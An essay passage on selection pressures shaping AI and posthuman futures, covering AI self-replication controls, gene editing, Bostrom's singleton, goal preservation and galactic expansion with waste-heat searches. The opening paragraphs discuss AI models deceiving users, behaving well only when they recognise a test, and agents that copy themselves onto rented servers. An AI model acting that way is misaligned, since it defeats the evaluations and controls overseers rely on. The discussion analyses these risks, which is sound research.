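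Boudry's best evidence for successful breeding is that AI companies retrain models that deceive users, and that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how closely they follow human intentions. This suggests that the corrections in the Price equation can outweigh any advantage from deception. But customers and regulators can reward only the honesty they can measure. If a model behaved well because it recognised a test, they would reward that ability too.

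In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh propose judging each system by whether it contains a working evolutionary loop. They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, how new variants arise, whether any pressures favour some variants over others, and whether it has access to tools such as cloud computers. An ordinary chatbot that forgets each conversation would fail most of these checks. An agent that rewrote its own instructions, saved them and rented servers to run more copies might pass them all, whatever its score on an intelligence test.

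Müller and his co-authors recommend preventing the loop from closing. They want human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself, records of where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests that penalise deception. They also call for licensing, staged releases and audits. Above all, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. Rana and Singh propose adding revocable digital signatures for each variant and a ban on agents that acquire cloud computers by themselves.

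In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power, which he blames for many deaths from air pollution. But he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is.

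Open-weight models would be the hardest to control completely. Nobody can delete a model from every hard drive that holds it, and people can remove a digital signature or refuse to install the software that checks it. Regulators could more easily monitor the large computers that run the most capable models, but that would miss smaller models that run on ordinary machines.

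## Could selection be ended, or inherited drives rewritten?

Controlling how AI systems reproduce might prevent a new round of natural selection, but the people in control would still have the drives they inherited from earlier selection. Some biologists have hoped for more, thinking that intelligent beings could take over the process that made them and decide what to become.

In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, the British biologist Julian Huxley wrote that it was as if man had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Man had not asked for the job and could not refuse it, because human activity was already determining the direction of evolution, whether or not anyone noticed. Huxley believed that the whole species could transcend itself. Most of the methods he proposed were mild, such as better education, spiritual training and attractive towns,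 but he also wanted a population policy that aimed at "quality of people, not mere quantity", and he did not say who would judge quality. Huxley was a eugenicist, and two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In *Human Evolution at the Crossroads*, a review of Huxley's later essays, the geneticist Walter Bodmer similarly wrote that people could now consciously control their own evolution and, as the dominant species, influence that of other living things.

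Influencing evolution is easier than controlling it, though. Fishermen didn't want smaller cod, but they have probably changed the evolution of Atlantic cod, because their nets catch the larger fish and so favour those that mature while still small. To direct evolution, people would have to foresee such effects and agree on which ones they wanted.

In *Consilience*, the American biologist Edward O. Wilson (1999) wrote that our species "is about to decommission natural selection, the force that made us". According to an OpenMind article on his later book *The Meaning of Human Existence*, he called the replacement "volitional selection", in which people redesign their biology and nature as they wish. Wilson did not want them to go far. The Christian Century reports that he expected few objections to replacing genes that cause disease, but warned that the "shopping list" of further improvements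 was endless and voted for "existential conservatism". The Christian Science Monitor's review of the same book quotes his plea that we "never even think of domesticating human nature".

Following Wilson's advice would not end natural selection. Modern medicine has greatly reduced child deaths, but selection continues because people still differ in how many children they have, partly for heritable reasons.

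### Editing the drives

The philosopher David Pearce wants to go much further than Wilson. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he imagines that parents will first choose among embryos and later edit the embryos' genes, and that adults will use software to help them edit their own cells. Smarter people could design better edits and become smarter still, so Good's loop would improve human brains rather than only machines. Pearce thinks changes passed from parents to children would take hundreds or thousands of years to accumulate, but that adults who edited themselves could advance much faster.

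Pearce particularly wants to change the brain's reward system, which produces pleasure and motivates us to seek more of it. People tend to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad luck, and Pearce would raise that level until misery became physically impossible. People who felt wonderful at any rank would have less reason to fight for a higher one. But unpleasant feelings also protect us. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Pearce suggests replacing suffering with "gradients" of bliss, so that a burnt hand would still feel good, but less good than a healthy one. This might work if the difference were large enough to make people pull their hands away.

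Vinn, who attributes overconsumption and war to inherited desires, has a narrower remedy. He thinks that within 50 to 100 years scientists could develop the genetic engineering to weaken greed and the desire for power, and to strengthen empathy, cooperation and long-term thinking. If people then lacked motivation, he would make them more intelligent, because he believes brilliant people always have motives other than money and power. That may be true, but they often want money and power as well.

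Both proposals face the same genetic problem. Doctors can already treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's blood cells, but that disease comes from a fault in one gene. As Vinn notes, many genes, each with a small effect, influence psychological traits. Removing one gene would therefore not remove greed, and many of the genes involved probably have other functions too. As evidence that engineers could raise intelligence, Vinn cites a 1999 experiment in which mice with extra copies of one gene learned faster. Pearce reports that these mice also seem to feel more pain. He suggests a second edit to reduce it, but admits that the complications would soon multiply.

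Pearce answers that leaving human nature alone is dangerous too. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and their weapons have improved since. This is a good reason to look for remedies, but genetic ones may come too late to affect the race to build superhuman machines. If Vinn's techniques arrived in 2075 and doctors used them on embryos, the first edited children would turn forty in 2115. Only editing adults' genes could work sooner, and nobody yet knows how to make an adult less ambitious that way.

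### Which motives would guide the editing?

People sometimes weaken an inherited drive on purpose. Millions now take semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, because their hunger conflicts with their wish to be slimmer or healthier. An ambitious executive has less reason to take a drug against ambition, since his ambition helps him get what he wants.

Parents would face a similar choice for their children. Pearce asks what parent would want "to give birth to a low-status depressive 'loser'", and predicts children who are faster than Usain Bolt and smarter than Einstein. He also hopes for saintliness, but his question appeals to the desire for status. If parents chose their children's drives, their own inherited desire for status would influence the choice.

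Some of these choices would cancel one another out. If every parent paid for an extra ten centimetres of height, no child would be taller relative to the others, and they would all need more food. Intelligence is different because a population of cleverer people could cure more diseases. A gentler temperament would also benefit everyone if everyone had it, but it could be a disadvantage to the only gentle child in a school. Parents acting separately would therefore tend to choose too much height and too little gentleness.

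Vinn would let scientists decide which traits to change, and asks them to change human nature no more than necessary. But knowing what an edit does doesn't make scientists any better than other people at deciding what we should want. They also compete for rank. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws that many scientists supported.

### Would people who refused out-reproduce the rest?

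Pearce expects most religious believers and traditionalists to refuse editing for themselves and their children. Whether that matters depends on how many children they have and how many of those children also refuse.

Suppose that 10% of people refuse and have 2.5 surviving children per couple, while those who accept have two. If all the children follow their parents, the ratio of refusers to accepters starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.25 in each generation. The refusers become a majority after:

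ln 9 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 10 generations

That is about 250 years. If a fifth of the refusers' children chose editing instead, the group would stop growing, because 2.5 × 0.8 is 2. The Amish, who reject many modern technologies, have large families and keep most of their children in the church. They grew from about 5,000 people in the early twentieth century to around 400,000 now.

Bostrom (2009) notes that our present reproductive instincts do not maximise fitness and that biological evolution needs many generations to reshape them. Editing could leave a population further from maximum fitness if contented people wanted fewer children. The philosopher David Benatar recommends that humanity die out through voluntary childlessness. Pearce answers that selection would defeat this plan, since the people who ignored it would have all the children. But selection would also work against Pearce's own edits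 if they made people less likely to reproduce.

Pearce hopes medicine will abolish ageing, but this would help the accepters only a little. If none of them died and each couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and their total would at most double. This would delay the refusers' majority by about three generations. A better defence would be to edit people to want more children, but that would carry forward the old drive to multiply in a stronger form.

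People who refused editing could also gain by exploiting those it had made more trusting. Pearce considers raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust, but warns that this would leave people "vulnerable to exploitation by the unenhanced". Oxytocin can also strengthen loyalty to one's own group and make people less friendly to outsiders. He prefers to give everyone something like mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which seeing someone cut a finger causes pain in one's own. This would discourage cruelty but make surgery difficult, and a person without it could still hurt everyone else. Edits that made people kinder would therefore be safest if everyone had them, which only an effective agreement or an authority could ensure.

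### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that even highly intelligent beings might lose everything we value if nobody controlled their evolution. He imagined a society of software minds that could copy themselves quickly and alter the copies. Their numbers would grow until most had barely enough resources to keep running. Those that spent less time or computing power on anything except work and reproduction would leave more copies, and over many generations the others would become rare.

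Bostrom described two ways this could end. In one scenario, minds stay conscious but do little except dull, repetitive work, because those that make time for play, art or friendship fall behind. In the other, minds outsource more and more of their functions to standard modules, perhaps starting with arithmetic and moving on to language and planning. Eventually only an efficient network of modules remains, and it has no experiences. Bostrom later compared such a society to "a Disneyland without children".

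Selection would remove consciousness only if minds could work just as well without it and dropping it saved resources. Pearce denies that minds could work as well without it. He thinks brains need consciousness to combine colours, edges and movements into a single picture of the world, and that digital computers cannot do this. If he is right, competition would preserve consciousness for the same reason it preserves eyesight. But his explanation relies on quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is not a mainstream view. Consciousness might also survive as a by-product of something useful if it uses no extra resources, since removing it would then bring no advantage. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which of these possibilities is true.

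The loss of leisure is easier to imagine, because something like it may have happened before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die. Almost nobody would have chosen this result, and no government existed that could have prevented it.

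Many modern customs seem to survive despite being competitive disadvantages. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suggests that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to eliminate such customs, and that selection could do so if progress slowed. A singularity could therefore weaken selection on customs while it lasted and leave the surviving customs exposed to selection afterwards.

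Bostrom's remedy is to change which kinds of mind leave the most copies. For example, an authority could tax minds that had given up everything except work and use the money to support those that still enjoyed music. A country acting alone could not do this for long, because its rivals would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore concluded that, under some conditions, only a singleton could prevent the loss. A singleton could be a dictator, a democratic world government, a dominant machine or a set of rules that people everywhere enforce. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but might solve coordination problems that many independent powers cannot.

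### Do we need full control?

Assadi names two alternatives to a world government. Independent states could coordinate closely enough to ban a practice that gave each of them an advantage, perhaps with the help of reliable lie detectors. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The economist Robin Hanson (2008) imagines settlements in space that would take far fewer resources to defend than to invade, though he allows that distant enemies might still have the resources for weapons that destroyed them. Easy defence would let a peaceful society keep its music and holidays, but it would not stop busier neighbours from taking all the empty territory.

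If an unchosen future is inevitable without at least one of these safeguards, its probability is at least the probability that all of them fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination fails if none does, and a 50% chance that defence gives no strong advantage if both fail. The probability of an unchosen future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Assadi gives no estimates, but argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident in at least one of the safeguards.

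*Ems evolve* (2017), a reply to Bostrom by the blogger Bayesian Investor, argues that partial enforcement may be enough ("ems" are software copies of human brains). Laws against drunk driving do not prevent all of it, but they keep it at a level people can tolerate. Likewise, a civilisation might let 1% or 2% of its minds break the rules and act only if rule-breaking became more common.

The time available to respond depends on how much the rule-breakers gain. With an advantage of 0.1% per generation, they would take about 4,600 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, which is plenty of time. If they left twice as many copies as everyone else, it would take fewer than seven generations. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that small changes to an existing em should be easy to outpace, while the step from biological people to ems could give too large an advantage to stop once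 it had begun.

Policing also takes less work when rule-breakers have only a small reproductive advantage. Inspectors would have to delete only about one rule-breaker in a thousand per generation to cancel a 0.1% advantage, but half of them to cancel a twofold advantage. Like the imperfect filter described earlier, this would fail if some rule-breakers could pass on a way of hiding.

However, even small advantages add up over many generations. Suppose that a mind needs 0.1% of its resources to store and run whatever makes it enjoy life, and leaves 0.1% fewer copies as a result. Without an enforced rule to prevent the decline, over 10,000 generations the ratio of such minds to competitors that lack this capacity would fall by a factor of about 22,000. Bayesian Investor worries that people would underestimate this kind of loss, but is fairly optimistic that they would cooperate to prevent it,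 because each would give up so little by obeying the rule. Engineers might also design minds that enjoyed their work, but this would not preserve idleness for those who value it.

The best precedent for such cooperation is the agreement to phase out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the goal, scientists could measure the gases in the air, and industry found substitutes. Consciousness would be much harder to regulate, because nobody can measure it and people disagree about which beings have it. Inspectors would also need access to almost any software, and would have to understand it well enough that its owner couldn't mislead them. Bayesian Investor suggests leaving some regions unregulated, perhaps whole planets, and checking only the information that leaves them. But the record of computer security gives little reason to expect those checks to catch everything.

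Even a perfect police force would end competition only within its own territory. Assadi notes in passing that competition would return whenever two civilisations from different planets met. If one spent a tenth of its resources on policing and the other spent nothing, the second would start with an advantage.

### How exactly can goals be copied?

A singleton trying to control evolution for millions of years would also have to keep its own goals from changing. Human institutions do this badly, partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi argues that human-level AI systems might do much better, since they need not die, can correct copying errors and could restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted.

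Suppose that a goal takes up 10 billion bits, a little over a gigabyte, and that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would collect about 10,000 errors a year. If a machine kept three copies and let the majority decide each bit once a year, an error would survive only if the same bit flipped in at least two copies. With p as the chance that one bit flips, the chance of this is about 3p², or three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further:

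| Number of copies | Average time between uncorrected errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than an hour |
| 3 | About 33 years |
| 5 | About 10 million years |
| 7 | About 3 trillion years |

Seven copies would therefore outlast the Sun, as long as their errors were independent. But a faulty update or a successful attack could change all seven at once, and the majority vote would then preserve the change.

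Preserving a goal's wording also does not fix its meaning. The ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in the American constitution has had the same wording since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it allowed the execution of people who had committed murder at 16, and in 2005 that it did not. A machine with the goal of protecting human life might similarly have to decide whether software copies of people count as human, or whether an edited descendant with no capacity for fear still does. Two machines with identical goals could learn different things about the world and reach different answers.

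The machine could return to an earlier version whenever its interpretation changed, but it would then lose whatever it had learned. It and its designers would need some way to tell drift from a better understanding. Exact copying stops selection from eroding values, whether they are good or bad. If the powerful states of 1700 had been able to copy their values perfectly, slavery might still be legal.

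### Is a singleton the dominance drive in another form?

A singleton would hold the kind of top rank that animals fight over, and no rival could take it away. If one country or company became a singleton by conquest, the inherited desire for rank would probably have helped, because people who care little for power seldom attempt conquest.

Competition among software minds might also produce an authority that could end selection. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such "superorganisms" could make global coordination easier, but could also override human values. If one of them won and then ended all competition, it would itself have been shaped by selection.

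A singleton could also come from an agreement among people who did not want to be ruined by competition. The villagers of Törbel limited the number of cows on their pasture without appointing a ruler, and a worldwide ban on one kind of self-copying mind could work in a similar way. It might leave other forms of competition alone, such as elections, markets and sports. Whether a singleton expressed a drive for dominance would depend on how much it controlled beyond what its purpose required, and on whether the people under it could change its rules or replace its officials.

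If those officials were human, they would be a weakness, because they would have the same desires for rank and control that Vinn wants to edit out. If the same government also ran the editing programme, the officials would be choosing the desires of the people who might one day replace them. An AI in charge would avoid that problem, but its goals would depend on training that nobody yet knows how to make fully reliable.

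Death has so far limited the damage rulers can do. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Assadi points out that if medicine abolished ageing, leaders could stay in power indefinitely, which would prevent the changes in values that come with each new generation. A singleton would need the same permanence to control evolution over millions of years, but then nobody could count on outliving a bad one.

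## Would an advanced civilisation expand without limit or stay compact?

A civilisation that had ended competition among its members would still have to decide how much of the universe to use. Futurists often compare the options on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the universe for computation, would take our descendants past the top of this scale.

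Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, finds a contradiction in forecasts that our descendants will continue to expand on a far larger scale. The people who make these forecasts usually attribute humanity's spread over the Earth to natural selection, which favoured those who filled empty habitats and left many offspring. But they also expect our descendants to become postbiological, with no genes to pass on, which would remove that cause of expansion. Ćirković calls the expansion they forecast "just new means toward old ends".

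The two beliefs conflict only if nothing else could keep the expansion going. People still crave sugar although the craving has lost its function, and software copies of humans might keep wanting territory in the same way. They might also find new reasons to want it.

### The empire-state and the city-state

Ćirković contrasts two deliberately simple models. An *empire-state* spreads from star to star, uses the resources of a growing region and keeps adding to its population. A *city-state* stays in or near its home planetary system and tries to do more with what it has. It may bring in material from neighbouring systems or even move, but it accepts limits to its growth, some of them self-imposed. Ćirković expects real civilisations to mix the two but to be closer to the city-state.

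Ćirković mainly argues that a society of software minds would have little motive to expand. It would have no infants to protect and no rivals for food. It could copy a mind using almost no resources, and could shape a simulated world far more freely than a planet. It would not need other stars for energy, at least for a very long time. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, whereas the gravity of a stellar remnant, such as a white dwarf or black hole, offers at least ten times as much. Ćirković expects such a city-state to keep watching the galaxy through telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek city-states kept agents abroad.

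Easy copying could have the opposite effect, though. In Bostrom's society of software minds, it makes selection very fast. Ćirković's conclusion holds only if the copies don't compete for the computers they run on.

Expansion would also be expensive. Ćirković thinks interstellar travel will never be cheap, and argues that even on Earth the Spanish and Portuguese empires cost more than they earned. A large civilisation would also be slow to coordinate. A signal takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, the four hours would feel like more than 450 years. These delays are a good reason for a mind to keep its own parts close together, but it could still send copies to other stars without staying in contact with them.

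The ethical argument against expansion is that colonists would damage any life they found. In 2003, NASA steered its Galileo spacecraft into Jupiter rather than risk contaminating Europa, a moon that might have life. Colonists would have to be much less careful than NASA was to settle a living planet, and taking resources from another intelligent species would be an act of aggression. But this argument does not apply to lifeless planets, and a civilisation that does not care about harming other life could ignore it.

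Ćirković's political argument against expansion is that an empire needs large forces, which its rulers can turn against their own citizens. He claims only a slight advantage for the compact city-state, since it can become totalitarian too. Its citizens might even be worse off, because they would have nowhere to go. An article in Nautilus also warns against expansion, arguing from evolutionary biology and international relations that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this view is largely flawed and could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

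He considers history his weakest evidence. There have been countless city-states, he writes, but no more than two dozen empires. Yet the Greek city-states founded hundreds of settlements around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, including Syracuse and Marseille. Each city stayed small because most of its colonies governed themselves. A civilisation could spread across a galaxy in the same way without forming an empire.

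### Smart's inner space

The futurist John Smart goes further than Ćirković and suggests that every advanced civilisation may be bound to turn inwards. He presented this *transcension hypothesis* at a Royal Society conference in 2010. It holds that intelligence, rather than spreading through space, moves into ever smaller and denser systems with richer simulations and more consciousness. At the physical limit, these systems would resemble black holes. Civilisations that reached this state might be able to meet almost instantly, compare what they had learned and perhaps make a new universe together.

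Smart bases this on a comparison with embryos. Evolution is hard to predict, but an embryo develops in much the same way every time. He suggests that universes may reproduce too, and that selection among them could have made the path of intelligence equally predictable. The comparison is weak because embryos develop reliably only after natural selection has acted on an enormous number of earlier ones, and nobody has observed even a second universe. Smart acknowledges that there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs about postbiological life.

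The computer industry has grown even as its machines have shrunk. A chip the size of a fingernail can now hold billions of transistors, yet factories and data centres have spread over more of the Earth. An advanced civilisation could likewise pack its minds as tightly as physics allows and still expand by building more of them around other stars.

Living near a black hole would also put a civilisation at a disadvantage, because time passes more slowly there. According to general relativity, a clock at 1.01 times the radius of a black hole's edge runs about ten times slower than a clock far away. The inhabitants would see events outside speed up, so they would spend less of their own time waiting for distant visitors. But they would do only a tenth as much thinking as distant rivals with equally good computers.

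### Selection at the frontier

Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, the few that expanded could end up with most of the territory. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonists spreading from one star system to the next. He assumed that the colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever arrives first keeps it. In this model, the colonists at the frontier are eventually those whose ancestors advanced fastest, whatever the founders wanted.

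Suppose colonies are 100 light years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light and one ship in ten survives. Patient colonists spend 300 years building 1,000 ships. Including the 200-year flight, they advance 100 light years every 500 years. Hasty colonists launch ten ships after 100 years, and on average one arrives. They advance 100 light years every 300 years. After 15,000 years, the hasty lineage is 5,000 light years from home and the patient lineage 3,000. The patient colonists have far more descendants, but those descendants repeatedly find the systems ahead of them already taken.

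In Hanson's model, the frontier moves at the highest speed x/T that satisfies this condition:

G = R ÷ (C × A) ≥ 1

x and T are the distance and time between one colony and the next, R is the resources a colony has for building ships, C is the resources needed to build one ship, and A is the number of ships a colony must launch for one to survive. G is therefore the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. At the frontier, G falls to exactly 1, because if it were higher, some colonists could launch earlier with fewer ships and pull ahead.

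Colonists would also devote many resources to making ships tougher. If one ordinary ship in a trillion would survive a journey, one in a million would survive if it were tough enough to travel twice as far through the same hazards. A million tough ships would therefore yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones. The "commons" in Hanson's title is the unclaimed universe, whose resources the colonists burn to stay ahead.

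This result requires many generations. *Space races* points out that ships with a long enough range would need only a few generations to settle a large region, so competition might lead to different strategies. With colonies 100 light years apart, crossing the galaxy takes about 1,000 generations, which is ample time for selection. If ships could instead fly directly from home to their final destinations, selection would have almost no time to act. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated their behaviour during a crucial era. A singleton could set rules before the first ships left, but it would have trouble enforcing them on ships travelling near the speed of light.

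### One exception may be enough

One civilisation that keeps expanding is enough to fill a galaxy, even if all the others stay compact. Suppose each civilisation has a 1% chance of ever producing a lineage that keeps expanding. If there are 100 such civilisations and their choices are independent, the chance that none expands is about 37%. If there are 1,000, it is about 0.004%. Even a few dissatisfied citizens with a ship might be enough to start such an expansion.

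However, civilisations' choices about expansion might not be independent. If expansion were unwise for reasons that every intelligent being eventually discovered, all of them might choose not to expand. Ćirković also mentions a proposal that efficient city-states could contain a neighbour that tried to build an empire. But to contain an empire across many stars, the city-states would themselves need a presence around many stars.

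A civilisation could also expand as a means to another goal. Suppose a city-state wants only to prove theorems for as long as possible. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of its mass into light every second, and nearly all of that light escapes into space unused. Other stars lose energy in the same way. A civilisation that wants to avoid this waste therefore has a reason to collect distant matter before the stars burn it. This weakens Ćirković's contrast between expansion and optimisation, because optimisation over a long enough period could require expansion.

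The gain from expanding might still be too small to justify the risk that machines thousands of light years away would change their goals and come back as rivals. A civilisation with a goal it can complete, such as proving one particular theorem, would not need a galaxy's resources either.

### How long could growth continue?

An empire-state cannot grow exponentially for ever. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output after:

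ln(1.9 × 10¹³) ÷ ln 1.02 ≈ 1,550 years

Most of that energy would have to be used away from the Earth, because the Earth could not shed the heat. From then on, the civilisation would need another Sun's worth of energy within 35 years, two more within the next 35 and four more within the 35 after that.

Space cannot supply energy at that rate. If colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, c, the volume they can reach after t years is:

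V = (4/3) × π × (ct)³

After t years, this volume grows by a fraction 3/t a year, so its growth rate falls below 2% a year after 150 years and below 0.3% after 1,000. Our part of the galaxy has about 0.004 stars per cubic light year. The table compares the energy needed with the stars in reach, starting from the year the civilisation uses all the Sun's light.

| Years after using the Sun's whole output | Energy needed, in Suns | Stars within reach at light speed |
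|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 17,000 |
| 400 | 2,800 | 1.1 million |
| 800 | 7.6 million | 8.6 million |
| 900 | 55 million | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 17 million |

Even if every star were as bright as the Sun and colonists could use all its light as soon as they arrived, growth of 2% a year would have to end after about 800 years. Most stars are much dimmer than the Sun, and no ship can travel at the speed of light, so growth would end sooner.

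A city-state could keep growing for a while by computing more efficiently. Today's AI chips use up to 170 million times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit at room temperature. Cooling the computers from 300 kelvins to 3 would lower that minimum by another factor of 100. Reaching that lower minimum could support at most about 1,200 years of 2% annual growth in computing without using more energy. By coincidence, using the light of the whole Milky Way, roughly 30 billion times the Sun's, would also allow about 1,200 years of growth, if the colonists could reach all of it in time. Reversible computing might extend a city-state's growth further, but not indefinitely.

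Exponential growth therefore lasts a few thousand years at most on either account. An empire-state could keep growing after that, but ever more slowly. In Hanson's model, rapid growth may also keep people at home while it lasts. In two cases he analysed, colonists did best to wait until local growth had slowed, because a colony whose resources are still multiplying quickly can launch a much larger fleet a little later.

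### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers can look for large civilisations by the heat they give off. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that if a civilisation captured its star's light, it would have to release the energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. Any large swarm of solar collectors around a star counts as a "Dyson sphere", even if it doesn't form a solid shell. Astronomers have looked for such swarms around single stars and across whole galaxies.

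Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, examined about five million stars within 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported seven red dwarfs that seemed to give off too much infrared. Swarms that captured between 7% and 17% of each star's light could explain the excess. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these stars and three similar ones. The stars looked like ordinary red dwarfs, and the spectra available for some of them showed no sign of the youth that usually goes with a dusty disc.

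Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the original seven stars with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a dusty galaxy far behind each star, about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from it in the sky. The WISE space telescope, which had supplied the original infrared data, could not separate objects that close together, so the galaxy's heat appeared to come from the star.

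The researchers had expected only two or three such coincidences, because they applied the odds of an overlap only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the relevant wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 overlaps. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure too high, because other checks would have removed many of the overlaps, but they think faint background galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

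Older data could not have settled the matter. Ren, Garrett and colleagues had already traced the infrared near one of the ten stars to a background galaxy. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), they checked the other nine for signs of the same problem. They found clear contamination in two, weaker signs in five and nothing obvious in the other two. One of the stars with no obvious contamination was among the two that Webb telescope observations then explained.

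Searches of whole galaxies have found no industry either. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), Jason Wright and colleagues concluded from WISE data that Type III civilisations are very rare in the nearby universe. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects, in which no galaxy had more than 85% of its starlight turned into waste heat. The search ruled out galaxies that aliens had almost completely enclosed, but it would have missed a civilisation that used half its galaxy's starlight, because ordinary dust also absorbs light and gives off infrared.

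Radio telescopes can help show whether a galaxy's infrared light comes from dust or from industry. Young, massive stars heat dust and produce radio waves when they explode, so galaxies that are bright in the infrared are usually bright in radio too. In *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, Chen and Garrett (2021) looked for galaxies with much more infrared than expected from their radio emission. They found four unusual sources and treated two little-known ones as possible hosts of a Type III civilisation. The red dwarfs are a reason to be cautious about these two candidates.

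The most detailed search so far is by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, using its brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm would dim the starlight and add the same amount of heat, so they looked for both effects together. They tested the method on 1,419 cases in which they had added artificial swarms of different sizes to the data. The smallest swarm they could detect captured 4–5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little dust and about 20% in dusty spirals like ours.

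None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. Curtis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. That limit is reasonable even though the sample is small, because if 3% of galaxies had swarms that the method could always detect, a random sample of 129 would include at least one 98% of the time. An active black hole can still confuse the analysis. When the researchers fitted a swarm to the galaxy M77, it appeared to capture 18% of the starlight. When they left out the galaxy's centre, the figure fell to 10%, which was consistent with zero.

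Larger samples have produced weaker or narrower limits. According to Curtis and colleagues, a 2016 search covered about three million galaxies but could detect only those that aliens had completely enclosed and kept extremely cold. A 2026 study of about 20,000 galaxies put waste heat below 1.7–2.9% of starlight. However, it assumed that every galaxy was as bright as the Milky Way, and it left out the galaxies where a civilisation would be hardest to distinguish from dust.

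### Are expanding civilisations on their way?

Civilisations may be expanding even though we see no sign of them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. If life has to pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that a planet has passed them all by time t grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so on most assumptions more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

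Their explanation is that "loud" civilisations set a deadline for others to evolve. Loud civilisations expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, which prevents newcomers like us from arising there. Anyone who evolves under an empty sky must therefore do so before loud civilisations fill the universe. The model needs only three numbers: the power n, the rate at which loud civilisations appear and the speed at which they expand.

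We do not see any loud civilisations, which suggests that they expand fast. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 90% of the speed of light, its light would reach us only about 110 million years before its ships. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years, and we would be much more likely to see it coming. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

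These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from any observation of an alien civilisation. If planets around small stars cannot support advanced life, for example because flares strip away their air, humans did not appear nearly as early. The empty sky is also an input to the model, so we cannot count it as a successful prediction.

Hanson and colleagues also draw a conclusion about quiet civilisations like Ćirković's city-states. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, then the more often this happens, the fewer quiet ones there can be for each loud one. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, the chance of one becoming loud has to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and below about one in ten million for us to expect one now. Ćirković and Smart could accept this calculation,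 since they think advanced civilisations almost never choose to expand, but they would need to explain why there are so few exceptions.

### Why an empty sky does not decide the question

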